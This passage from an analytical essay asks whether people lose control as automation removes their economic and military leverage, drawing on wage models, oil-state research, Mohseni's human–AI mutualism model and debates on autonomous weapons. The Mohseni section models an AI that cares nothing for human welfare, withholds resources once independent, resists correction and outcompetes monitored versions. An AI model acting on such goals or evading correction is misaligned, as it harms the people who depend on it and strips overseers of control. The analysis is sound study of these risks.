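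Automation then pulls wages in opposite directions. Cheap welds allow the plant to build more cars, which makes people who can do wiring more valuable. But the former welders also look for work in the wiring shop and compete with the people already there. With a fixed stock of machines, Korinek and Suh find, the first effect dominates at low levels of automation and the second at higher levels, so wages rise and then fall. They go on falling until labour is no longer scarce relative to machines. Write Φ for the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* for the stock of machines and other capital, and *L* for labour. Labour stops being scarce when

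Φ / (1 − Φ) > *K* / *L*.

Beyond that point there are more people than are needed for the tasks only people can do, and too few machines to do all the rest. Some people have to go back to work that machines can also do, and the wage falls to what a machine would earn for the same work. In the paper's simulations, *K*/*L* starts at 4.6 and machines can already do 61% of tasks. If the stock of machines did not grow, wages would already be just past their peak, which comes at about 58%, and would reach this floor at 82%. Building more machines raises wages and delays the fall to the floor, so Korinek and Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation.

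They simulate four versions of the race.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | Collapse after about three years |
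| Bout of automation | A rapid burst, then a long tail of harder tasks | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

In Korinek and Suh's model, the future of wages depends mostly on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. They give the brain's finite computing power as a reason to think there is. If so, machines eventually do everything and wages collapse however much people save. If there is no limit, wages can rise forever as long as automation is slow enough. For one standard distribution of tasks and their chosen parameters, that means machines take over less than about 18% of the remaining tasks each year. But this optimistic case is fragile, because when they add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, with a tenth of output going to its owners, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual.

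People could also decide to reserve some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, and calculate that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even if machines could do everything.

This range of outcomes matters for the wider argument about control. The blogger lydianottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that the only chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* follows the baseline AGI scenario. The same model has other scenarios, and in two of them people's work keeps or regains its value.

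In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), who had helped to measure the effects of earlier robots, models the end point of automation. He assumes that some finite amount of computing power, or compute, can replicate each kind of useful work, including physical work, for which compute controls machinery. He also assumes that the total supply of compute grows without limit.

He then separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed level without limiting growth. His suggested bottlenecks include producing food and energy, logistics, science, national security and decision making. Supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality and the work of judges. If only people did some bottleneck task, growth would eventually stall for lack of people, so using compute for that task always becomes worthwhile in the end. People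 may keep doing some supplementary work because they do it cheaply enough that automating it would waste compute.

Once compute can do all the bottleneck work, human labour and compute simply add together. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the supply of compute, *H* is the amount of compute needed to replicate everything that people do, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. Workers earn *A* × *H* in total, so their share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*). Say that *H* is 100. When *Q* is also 100, workers receive half of all income. When *Q* has grown to 9,900 they receive 1%, although their wages have not fallen at all. That 1% is also the share of output that would disappear if everyone stopped working, which is what Restrepo means when he writes that "we would not be missed". Today, he observes, the economy would collapse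 if half of us stopped.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be no lower than before AGI, because workers could otherwise set up a zone without AGI and earn their old wages there. Wages can fall in Korinek and Suh's model, but from a different baseline. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no compute at all. Korinek and Suh start from one in which machines already do most tasks and have thereby made the remaining human tasks more valuable, a gain that workers can later lose. Restrepo also finds that if better algorithms, rather than more compute, determine the pace of automation, wages in an occupation drop suddenly when machines become able to do its last task. He adds that the argument about the AGI-free zone fails if the zone has to compete for other scarce resources.

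Factory evidence bears on the first of his assumptions. A robot that fails two times in three with a dustpan shows that replicating hands is still expensive, but the model assumes only that the cost is finite. The second assumption is easier to challenge, because chips, power stations and robots all take land and materials. Korinek and Suh's result on minerals shows how much a fixed resource can change the outcome, though in their model it lowers wages rather than protecting them.

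### Redirecting a factory without workers

A labour share near zero would still not be a loss of control, and neither model could show one, because in both of them people always get the goods they ask for. Korinek and Suh's economy has a single representative household, which supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When its wages collapse, it lives on its returns from capital and goes on saving and spending as it wishes. Restrepo predicts that machines will take over decision making, but in his model a decision is one more input to production, like a weld. Restrepo fixes in advance what counts as valuable output, and a competitive economy produces as much of it as possible.

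A factory without workers does not show that people have lost control of it. If managers still set its models and volumes, it is, if anything, easier to direct than a factory with a workforce. The current evidence comes from plants that are far from worker-free. According to Automotive World, Mercedes-Benz employees taught the earlier Apollo robots by operating them remotely. The newer Apollo fills trays in the order each vehicle requires, and people at the company still decide which vehicles to build.

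Software would go further than replacing workers if it chose products and suppliers and people could no longer reject its choices. However good its recommendations are, a company's board can overrule them and find out whether they were right if the company keeps a few designers and buyers who can work out an alternative. The board loses this ability when nobody can judge the software's plan, or when the company has no means of carrying out a different one. Competition may push companies to give up this ability because keeping it costs money and seldom seems necessary.

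The public has arguably never decided what car factories make, except by buying or refusing to buy. Customers who refuse to buy an ugly car put the same pressure on its maker whether a person or a program designed it, and a program that builds what sells would be responding to people. One company's board could lose control of its plant while customers kept their influence over the industry, as long as they had money to spend and competing makers to choose from. People would lose control of manufacturing as a whole only if the same failure occurred across most of the industry, so that buyers, boards or governments could not get a change they wanted from any manufacturer.

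Taking the work back from robots would require skills as well as rights. In the German finding about young workers, firms reduced their workforces without dismissing the people who already knew the trade. A country could continue this way with hardly any layoffs until its last experienced workers retired, and only then discover that it had nobody to teach their replacements.

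## The argument that people keep control only while they are needed

Kulveit and colleagues' thesis of gradual disempowerment is that governments and companies have done what people want largely because they had to, since no economy or state could run without people. Machines able to do the work would end that dependence. This differs from a loss of skills, because a country that had forgotten how to build cars could still have a government that did what its voters wanted.

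### The six claims

In plainer words than the original, the argument runs as follows.

1. Economies, states and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
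4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If the systems drift far enough, and do so together, people will become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

Conclusion: replacing people step by step could permanently disempower humanity, even if no machine ever seized power.

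Claims 3 and 6 describe what would happen *if* society came to depend less on people, so the argument also needs the premise that it will. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between firms and between states to cause this. The expectation of automation can speed it up, because few people will spend years learning a trade they think machines will soon take over.

The argument depends mainly on claim 2's distinction between explicit and implicit influence. Explicit influence is deliberate, as when people vote or boycott a coffee brand because of how it treats growers. Implicit influence does not have to be intended. Coffee reaches the shops because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and customers can afford it mainly because someone pays them to work. Rulers likewise need taxpayers, clerks and police officers, any of whom can be slow to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues add that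 even authoritarian governments have needed educated workers, and that in South Korea and Taiwan the resulting investment in schools helped to bring democracy roughly two generations later. A strike is both kinds of influence, since workers call it deliberately but it succeeds only if somebody needs their work.

They suspect that the implicit influence people have because they are needed matters more than elections do, and that people overlook it because every society so far has had it. This also makes the idea hard to test, since nobody can compare a society that needs people with one that does not.

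Historians and economists can check whether economies and states have broadly served people (claim 1) and whether companies, governments and culture influence one another (claim 5). They can also check whether both kinds of influence in claim 2 exist. But claim 2 also assumes that rulers and employers have treated people decently largely because they needed them, and less from conviction, habit or respect for the law. Claim 3 extends that assumption to the future. Claim 4 assumes that the people who deploy AI will let it pursue profit or power where this harms others. Claim 6 is a forecast, for which nobody has data. A critic can accept the argument's whole account of the past and still reject its conclusion, by denying that people in power would do less for others once they stopped needing them.

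### A state with 100 units of revenue

Suppose a state's rulers receive 100 units of revenue a year, 80 of which come from the citizens' work. The citizens demand a free press and better hospitals, which would cost the rulers 30 units a year. If the rulers refuse, the citizens will stop working and paying taxes. The rulers concede because refusing would cost them 80.

Later, machines under the rulers' command take over most of the work. Revenue is still 100, but the citizens now produce only 5 of it. When they repeat their demand and threat, refusing would cost the rulers 5 and conceding would still cost 30, so the rulers refuse. They need not have become any crueller, because they are still choosing the option that costs them less.

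The result depends on how much the citizens produce as well as their share. If they still produced 80 while machines raised total revenue to 1,600, their share would also be 5%, but a strike would still cost 80 and the rulers would still grant a demand that cost 30. This resembles Restrepo's model, in which workers' share of income shrinks towards zero while their wages hold up. Such citizens would suffer relative but not absolute disempowerment. They could keep what they had, but they could not obtain a concession that had grown with the economy, because it would cost the rulers 480 (30% of 1,600) and a strike would cost them only 80.

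The example also assumes that the citizens act together. If the rulers thought a general strike had only a one-in-four chance of happening, their expected loss would be 20, and they would refuse even citizens who produced 80. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay that makes much the same case as Kulveit and colleagues, argues that a group has power if it can coordinate and has either weapons or work that others need. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were poor, illiterate and scattered. Soviet citizens were literate and the state needed their work, but censorship and surveillance kept them from organising. Many people have had very little say even though their rulers needed them.

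On this argument, people could all have jobs and still lose control if nobody depended on their work. The essay considers a future in which machines do the farming, manufacturing and transport while people find well-paid work as fitness instructors, personal chefs, craft brewers and podcasters. If all the podcasters went on strike, nothing would happen. Rich countries have already moved most of their workers into services without becoming less free, which might seem to count against the argument. The essay replies that services make up about 80% of the French economy, yet workers in the remaining 20% can still paralyse the country, and office workers benefit from the power of lorry drivers and dockers. It acknowledges as a weakness that this reply is hard to falsify. The reply implies that nothing need go wrong until machines have replaced almost everybody in the essential jobs, so decades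 of good news would not count against it.

An enforceable election can replace nearly all the leverage that the citizens lost. With an election added to the example, citizens still produce 5, but rulers who refuse the demand will also lose the next vote, and holding office is worth 60 to them. They would lose 65 in total by refusing, so they concede.

For the argument to succeed, the election must weaken as well. Let *p* be the probability that a lost election really removes the rulers. They concede when

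5 + 60*p* > 30,

which means when *p* is above about 0.42. The rule does not have to be perfect, and an election that had an even chance of removing them would be enough. What could push *p* below that level is a change in who enforces the result. Judges have to rule against the government, officials have to count honestly, and police and soldiers have to refuse to keep a defeated president in office. If machines that obeyed the president did these jobs, he could stay.

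A country could automate all its production and still keep human judges, election officials and soldiers to enforce its rules. Anyone who applies the argument to a democracy therefore has to show either that automation would also replace these people, or that rulers who no longer needed workers would find a way to change the rules. *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* describes a democracy that did not need its voters as fragile and sustained mostly by inertia. Such inertia can last a long time, though, and the essay does not estimate how long.

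### Oil states as a test

Some governments have managed largely without taxing their people, though no society has yet managed without human work. These governments, known as rentier states, get most of their income from sources such as payments for oil, which only a small part of the population works to produce. If rulers listen to people because they need them, the rulers of rentier states would be expected to listen less.

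Early writers on oil and democracy relied mostly on case studies from the Middle East, where nearly every government was authoritarian whether or not it had oil. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test whether a country's fuel exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its democracy score five years later on a scale from 0 to 10. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the country's earlier score. Greater reliance on oil predicted a lower score, by about 1.5 points for a country as reliant as Nigeria or Kuwait. Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect. Farm exports, which employ far more people and send less money straight to the government, did not.

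Ross then looked for the reason oil was linked to less democracy. Governments that raised more of their revenue through ordinary taxes were more democratic. Allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, so low taxes could explain part of the effect but not most of it. The link between taxes and democracy was also weaker when he measured democracy two or three years later instead of one. Higher government spending was also linked to less democracy, which is consistent with rulers using oil money to keep people content.

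In a footnote, Ross reports that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used fixed effects, a method that essentially compares each country with itself over time. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, challenges the theory with this kind of comparison. It argues that countries with oil may be undemocratic for other lasting reasons, which a comparison between countries can mistake for an effect of oil. Their data went back to 1800, and in their main test, which covered 163 countries, more oil income went, if anything, with slightly more democracy. They also examined, one by one, 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, and found the pattern the theory predicts in only eight.

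Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied using the same data. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s foreign companies kept much of the profit in most producing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from half in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. A theory about what rulers do with oil money cannot apply to years when they had little of it. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers. They also pointed out that the study of 53 countries had no comparison group. Oil producers did become more democratic on average after the mid-1970s, but other countries did so faster.

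The effect reappears in this reply, but its size depends on when the change came. If the change came in 1980, a large rise in oil income (about $2,600 a head) lowered a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. If it came in 1984, the same rise lowered the score by 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross calculate that oil explains about 3% of the changes in democracy within oil-producing countries after 1984. They think these figures understate the true effect because they are averages that include democracies, where other studies find that oil makes no difference.

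Most of this research measured how much oil a country produced or exported, whereas the theory concerns where its government gets its money. *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2014) tested the theory with a new data set that separates taxes from other income, such as oil revenue. Across several statistical methods, governments with more non-tax revenue were consistently less democratic. The evidence that collecting more tax makes a government more democratic was mixed, and Prichard and colleagues suspect that this relationship is more complicated. The difference matters for the argument about machines because non-tax revenue may help rulers to pay off or suppress their opponents, which is a different mechanism from making concessions to people they need. The data support the effect of non-tax revenue better than the effect of rulers needing people.

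If oil weakens democracy, countries should become more democratic as their oil production declines. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries from ten years before their oil production peaked to twenty years after. The exact year of a peak is hard to predict, so rulers had little chance to prepare for it. Relative to the trend among the oil producers, democracy scores were flat before the peak and rose by about 9 points out of 100 within fifteen years after it. In the countries with revenue data, government revenue fell by about 10 percentage points of GDP within ten years. Protests for democracy increased and elections became more competitive. State violence did not rise in response, and after ten years it fell sharply. However, the producers that peaked after 1980 had been falling further behind countries without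 oil in the years before the peak. Afterwards the gap mostly stopped growing, but it remained large.

Specialists still disagree about whether there is a political resource curse. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, find that results differ considerably between regions and that substantial evidence points the other way. In *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* (2021), they argue that oil's apparent power to keep autocrats in office disappears once the data are corrected for which states survived to be included. If oil helped some small monarchies become independent countries, the data would include oil-rich autocracies that might not otherwise have existed. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, think that the field may be further from agreement than it was a decade earlier. *Oil discoveries and democracy* compares countries with estimates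 of how each would have developed without its discoveries, and estimates that the discoveries lowered democracy by 8% on average, with the effect depending on institutions. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, find that oil has not transformed politics in Guyana, a recent and very large producer, in the way the theory predicts.

Together, these studies make it likely that oil money has helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980. They do not show that it reliably does so, or that it turns democracies into autocracies.

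### Norway

Norway is evidence against the view that rulers serve people only out of need. In the mid-1990s its fuel exports were 13% of its economy, which put it sixteenth on Ross's list of oil-reliant states, one place above Iran, yet it has stayed thoroughly democratic. Ross names Norway, Britain and the United States as places where large oil discoveries had no discernible antidemocratic effect. His model predicts less harm to democracy in richer countries. In a country of twenty million people with an average income of $800, a new field that exported $10 billion of oil a year would lower the country's democracy score by nearly a full point on his ten-point scale. With an average income of $8,000, the score would fall by about a sixth of a point.

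One explanation is that Norway never stopped needing its people. Most of its economy is outside the oil industry, and its government still taxes wages and purchases heavily. On this view, the theory correctly predicted that little would change.

Another explanation is that Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, so voters and courts had a say in how the money was used. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) supports this, finding that windfalls had no effect on the political system in democracies.

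These explanations have different implications for automation. If Norwegians kept control because the state still needed their work and taxes, their example gives no reason to expect that people would keep control once the state stopped needing them. If their institutions protected them, other democracies might also keep control as they automate, provided their institutions are working well beforehand. Norway's example cannot show which explanation is right, because the state needed its people and the institutions were also in place.

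### From oil to machines

Oil lets a government do without many of its taxpayers, but Saudi Arabia and Kuwait still need soldiers, police officers, clerks, doctors and engineers. Ross found that oil exporters spent more on their armed forces, but found no sign that they employed more soldiers. Machines could in principle replace all these people, so the record of oil states may understate how much control people would lose. The record may also overstate the loss, because the studies mostly concern autocracies that failed to become democracies, while the worry about machines is largely that democracies would stop being democratic.

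A nationalised oil company pays the state directly, but income from machines would go first to the companies that owned them, and the government would have to tax it. Rulers would then depend on a few large firms instead of millions of workers. This could leave citizens with little influence, but rulers would still not be free to do as they liked. The history that Andersen and Ross describe suggests that this difference matters, since oil had no clear ill effect on democracy when foreign companies kept most of the profit.

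Oil also runs out, and rulers whose fields decline have to turn back to their people for revenue. In many countries, people gained influence when this happened. Machines that build and repair other machines would not decline like oil fields, so nothing comparable would force rulers to depend on people again.

The precedent of oil states supports the fear of a comfortable population without influence better than the fear of a starving one. Much of the theory of the rentier state is about rulers who spend generously so that people will not ask for a say. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) push the analogy too far in *Position*, a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI. They write that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, mainly because their governments have no incentive to look after them. That is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly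 prosperous.

At most, the evidence from oil states shows that the mechanism can operate when one form of dependence weakens. No oil state has come close to ending every form of dependence, so the evidence cannot show what would happen in that case.

### People who have rights without working

Pensioners, young children and many disabled people do no paid work, yet in democracies they still have legal rights and public support, and most of the adults can vote. This seems to refute the claim that people keep their rights only while others need their work. *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* treats a version of this objection as the most likely way its own argument could fail. Older people in Western countries hold a great deal of political power without having jobs, because the people who have the jobs and weapons would rather keep the system going than see it collapse.

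Defenders of the argument reply that these groups are protected by people who do have leverage. A pensioner has sons and daughters who drive trains and staff police stations, and a government that cut off her pension would have to deal with them. Workers also have a personal interest in defending pensions and disability benefits, since nearly all of them hope to grow old and any of them could become disabled. Children will become workers themselves.

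The reply explains pensions well. It is less convincing about people with severe lifelong disabilities and no family, because no worker needs them and few workers expect to be in their position. Their rights seem to rest on moral conviction and on laws that apply to everyone. The objection therefore succeeds against the strict claim that people can have rights only if others need them.

A weaker version of the argument still holds, that people without leverage keep their rights only if somebody with leverage wants them to. Suppose a country has 100 adults, of whom 60 work and 40 do not. Almost every worker is related to someone among the 40 and expects to join them eventually. If machines did all the work and one adult commanded the machines, the other 99 would be in the pensioners' position, but without any workers whose leverage could protect them. The person in command could look after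 his own elderly parents privately. Everyone else would have to rely on his goodwill, or on laws that he could not change or ignore.

### Human–AI mutualism

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument. In biology, a mutualism is a relationship in which both partners do better than they would without each other. Some economists and heads of AI companies hope for a lasting mutualism between people and AI, in which people remain useful and so keep their bargaining power. Mohseni examines whether this could last if AI became far more capable than people.

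In his model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources. People receive a share *x*, and the AI uses the rest to pursue some goal. At full productivity, the AI produces an amount κ of whatever it is pursuing from each unit of resources, so κ measures its capability. It works at full productivity only if people receive at least *x̄*, the share needed to keep human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. Otherwise, its productivity falls to a fraction θ of the full level. This fraction ranges from 0, for an AI that can do nothing without people, to 1, for an AI that is just as productive without them. The share *x*ₕ would leave people exactly as well off as they were before AI.

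The main theorem concerns an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. A division that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists if and only if

θ < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ).

Without people, the AI produces κθ. If it gives them a share *x* of the resources and they cooperate, it produces κ(1 − *x*), so it gains only if *x* is less than 1 − θ. People gain only if *x* is more than *x*ₕ, and they can keep working only if *x* is at least *x̄*. A suitable share therefore exists exactly when 1 − θ is larger than both *x*ₕ and *x̄*. The AI's capability, κ, multiplies both outputs and so cancels out of the comparison. However capable the AI was, it would still have to share if it could not run without people in the power stations.

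Suppose AI has made people five times as productive with whatever resources they have. In Mohseni's formula for human welfare, they then need a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before, so *x*ₕ is 0.2. Let *x̄* be 0.1. If the AI would lose half its output without people, any share between 0.2 and 0.5 suits both sides. If it would lose only a tenth, it will not give up more than 0.1, and no division works. A good bargain stops being possible when θ, the share of its output the AI would keep without people, reaches 0.8. Similarly, in the earlier example, a concession of 0.3 was worthwhile for the rulers when citizens produced 80 of the 100 units and θ was 0.2, but not when citizens produced 5 and θ was 0.95.

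The theorem gives only the conditions under which a good bargain is possible, and people might not get one even then. A party with nearly all the bargaining power will give the other side just enough to keep it working, or as much as it would have without an agreement. Either could be less than people had before AI. Mohseni also proves that interchangeable groups of suppliers gain nothing from being collectively needed, because competition reduces each group's reward to what it would get without an agreement. Leverage belongs to whoever controls something the AI cannot obtain elsewhere, such as the supply of advanced chips. A small elite might keep this leverage long after most people had lost theirs.

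Once the AI is fully independent, exchange cannot protect people, and they stay better off only if the AI gives some weight to their welfare. Mohseni calls this weight α, from 0 for none to 1 for an AI that cares about nothing else, and proves that it must be at least

κ*x*ₕ / (κ*x*ₕ + *b*),

where *b* is human welfare before AI, about 0.63 in his units. With *x*ₕ at 0.2, the minimum is 0.76 when κ is 10 and 0.97 when κ is 100. The exact numbers depend on the units, but the direction does not. A more capable AI gives up more of its own goal for each unit of resources it leaves to people, so it must care about them more.

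Competition makes that care hard to preserve. Suppose some versions of an AI leave a fifth of their resources to people while others keep everything, and that versions with more resources spread faster. The selfish versions will spread unless penalties take at least a fifth of their resources on average. If monitors caught them half the time and took away 30%, the average loss would be 15%, too little to stop them.

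The algebra is correct, but its assumptions are disputable. Mohseni assumes without proof that AI becomes less dependent on people as it becomes more capable. This would happen if robots could run the whole supply chain for computing, but new tasks that only people can do might keep appearing. The claim that AI must care almost perfectly about people depends on the AI having goals that no amount of resources would satisfy. If human productivity grew as fast as the AI's capability, so that *x*ₕ shrank as κ rose, the required weight would stay well below 1.

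The argument also assumes that the AI wants resources that people need. An AI with no use for people might leave them alone, and they would then keep what they had. Mohseni accepts this, and says that the mutualism would have ended without leaving anyone worse off than before AI. Harm comes from competition for land, energy and materials. He notes that most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

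The basic model measures welfare, not control, so it would count well-fed people with no say in anything as a success. In an extension, Mohseni supposes that people also value the ability to correct the AI. The AI must then care somewhat about people even if its goals are modest, because correction threatens whatever goals it has. The more likely people are to correct it, the more it must care about them to accept their power to do so.

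The model also treats the AI as a party with goals of its own, which people who regard machines as tools will reject. Mohseni replies that if AI remains a tool, the other party is the people who control it, and α measures how much they care about everyone else. The theorem then describes a conflict among humans and doesn't depend on machines having goals.

People who were no longer useful could still have one kind of leverage, the ability to do damage. A fully independent AI will accept a division that leaves people better off than before only when γ, the fraction of its potential output that it would lose in a conflict, is greater than *x*ₕ. If *x*ₕ is 0.2, people would have to threaten more than a fifth of that output. A threat of fixed size also weakens as output grows, since damage of 3 units is 30% of an output of 10 but only 3% of 100. Mohseni does not count such an arrangement as mutualism,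 because the stronger side would be better off if the weaker one did not exist. Historically, such threats have depended mostly on people with weapons, including soldiers who might refuse an order or change sides.

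## Defence: armies that no longer depend on soldiers

Rulers can send soldiers against factory workers who stop supporting them, but they have no one to send if they lose the support of the soldiers. An army that could fight without soldiers would remove this limit on rulers' power, even if every weapon worked exactly as its commanders intended.

Suppose a president loses an election, refuses to leave office and sends armed robots to clear protesters from the capital's main square. The robots obey his every order, including when to fire and when to stop. Citizens have lost control of their government even though a human fully controls its weapons. International talks about "killer robots" deal almost entirely with control of the weapons.

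### Control over a weapon

A remotely operated weapon has a human pilot who chooses the target and decides whether to fire. For this reason, The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing* does not count the drones that the United States flew over Afghanistan as killer robots. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets by processing sensor data, without human input.

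With some weapons, a person supervises the machine and can step in to stop an attack, an arrangement engineers call "human on the loop". American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and avoids the word "control". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) explains why. An operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still press the button by reflex whenever the machine recommended a strike, with hardly any judgement.

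The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) asked what people need, besides a button to press, to control an autonomous system. Their paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, sets two conditions, and a system must meet both.

The first, which they call tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander would call off an attack because children were present, the weapon must be able to detect children and hold its fire. It must do this reliably across situations that might have arisen, not just in the one that did. They illustrate the difference with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It seemed to do well, but an inspection showed that it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. A weapon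 could pass its tests in the same way and then fail on a battlefield that looked different.

The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for the results. This person need not be in control when the harm happens. A drunk driver may be unable to steer at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink and drive. The responsible person needs suitable training and a practical way to act on the responsibility (Kozlovski, 2025, *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*), so naming a scapegoat does not satisfy the condition.

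On this account, a weapon can be under human control without anyone approving each shot. A commander who understood a weapon well, and released it only where it would behave as intended, could satisfy both conditions hours before it fired. Some critics of autonomous weapons reject this and want a person to decide on every attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did not fully agree with either side. They thought the robots of 2018 would fail the tracking condition on a real battlefield, where a machine would have to tell ordinary civilians from civilians who appeared to be taking part in armed resistance. They also doubted that existing military procedures would be enough for future weapons.

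Kozlovski points out that moral reasons sometimes fail to favour one course of action, a problem that better sensors would not solve. A commander may have to choose between striking at once, which endangers civilians, and waiting, which endangers the troops. If the moral reasons do not settle the matter, nobody can say which choice a machine should have made to track them.

The more important gap for politics is that the account does not specify whose reasons the machine must track. They could be those of an operator, a programmer, a general or a legislator. The only restriction, as *Human-controllable AI* (2025) also notes, is that they must belong to human beings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. The president's robots could count as such a system, because they respond to his reasons and a loyal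 general understands what they do and accepts responsibility for it. A defender of the account could reply that the protesters' right to live is one of the relevant reasons, so robots that shoot them fail the test. The account leaves room for that reply because it requires a judgement about which reasons are relevant, but in the square the president makes that judgement.

### The Geneva decision

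Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In September 2026, a group of government experts finished a report on possible rules, and a review conference met in Geneva that November to decide what to do with it. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiating a rule book, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States wanted five years to discuss optional guidelines and that Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda.

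On 21 November, the delegates reached a compromise that gives experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the compromise, pointing out that 163 states in a UN committee had called for negotiations a month earlier.

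Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not protect protesters. When governments extended the convention to civil wars in 2001, they expressly excluded riots and other internal disturbances. Unless negotiators give the new rules a wider scope, a government could obey them in every war and still use autonomous weapons against its own citizens. Only human rights law and the country's own institutions would then restrain it.

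### Soldiers who can refuse

A ruler who wants to ignore an election or close a parliament against determined opposition needs thousands of armed people to help. They may refuse, desert or change sides, and some will have relatives among the opposition. A ruler who doubts their loyalty may never give the order. Obedient machines would remove both the refusals and the ruler's fear of them. This is the military form of the argument that people have influence because others need them.

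Suppose a president's plan needs all 20 unit commanders to obey, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so. The plan has about a 12% chance of success. If machines replace most of the units and he needs only two commanders, each still 90% likely to obey, the chance rises to 81%.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers in a coup mainly want to avoid fighting one another, so each tries to work out which side the others will join. A few visible refusals can therefore bring down a coup, and a convincing show of success can win over officers who dislike it. A machine that had no preference about which side won would not try to predict which side others would join.

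The best-known data on refusal come from research on protest. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them against governments or occupiers. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. One reason they give is that soldiers find it harder to justify shooting at unarmed people and are more likely to change sides. Chenoweth later wrote in *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (Dawson College, 2017) that defections by security forces dramatically increased a nonviolent campaign's chance of success.

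The Philippines is one of Chenoweth's examples. In February 1986 President Ferdinand Marcos claimed victory in an election that he was widely believed to have stolen. His defence minister and a senior general rebelled and shut themselves in two military camps in Manila with a few hundred soldiers. Huge crowds filled the avenue outside. Marines arrived in armoured vehicles, found civilians praying in the road and turned back. Helicopter crews whom Marcos had sent against the rebels landed in their camp and joined them. Marcos fled the country on 25 February, three days after the rebellion began.

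Three years later in Beijing, a general's refusal did not stop the government from using force against protesters. When the Chinese government declared martial law against student-led protests in May 1989, crowds blocked the first convoys and the troops withdrew. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men into the city. The government replaced him, and his army went in under other officers. A court martial later sent him to prison. On the night of 3 June troops shot their way towards Tiananmen Square, killing hundreds of people and possibly many more. The government could proceed without Xu because most of its other generals obeyed.

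The statistics probably overstate how much defections achieve by themselves. Soldiers tend to abandon a ruler who already looks finished, so some defections result from a campaign's success. Defections also do not guarantee that power passes to the public. Chenoweth warned of this using the example of Egypt, where the army gave up on President Hosni Mubarak in 2011 and then took charge itself.

Dependence on soldiers makes it harder for a ruler to act alone, but it also gives soldiers power they may use badly. Chile's armed forces overthrew an elected government in 1973, and officers in many other countries have done the same. A democracy whose weapons obeyed only lawful civilian authorities would be safer from its own generals.

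### Mass armies and the vote

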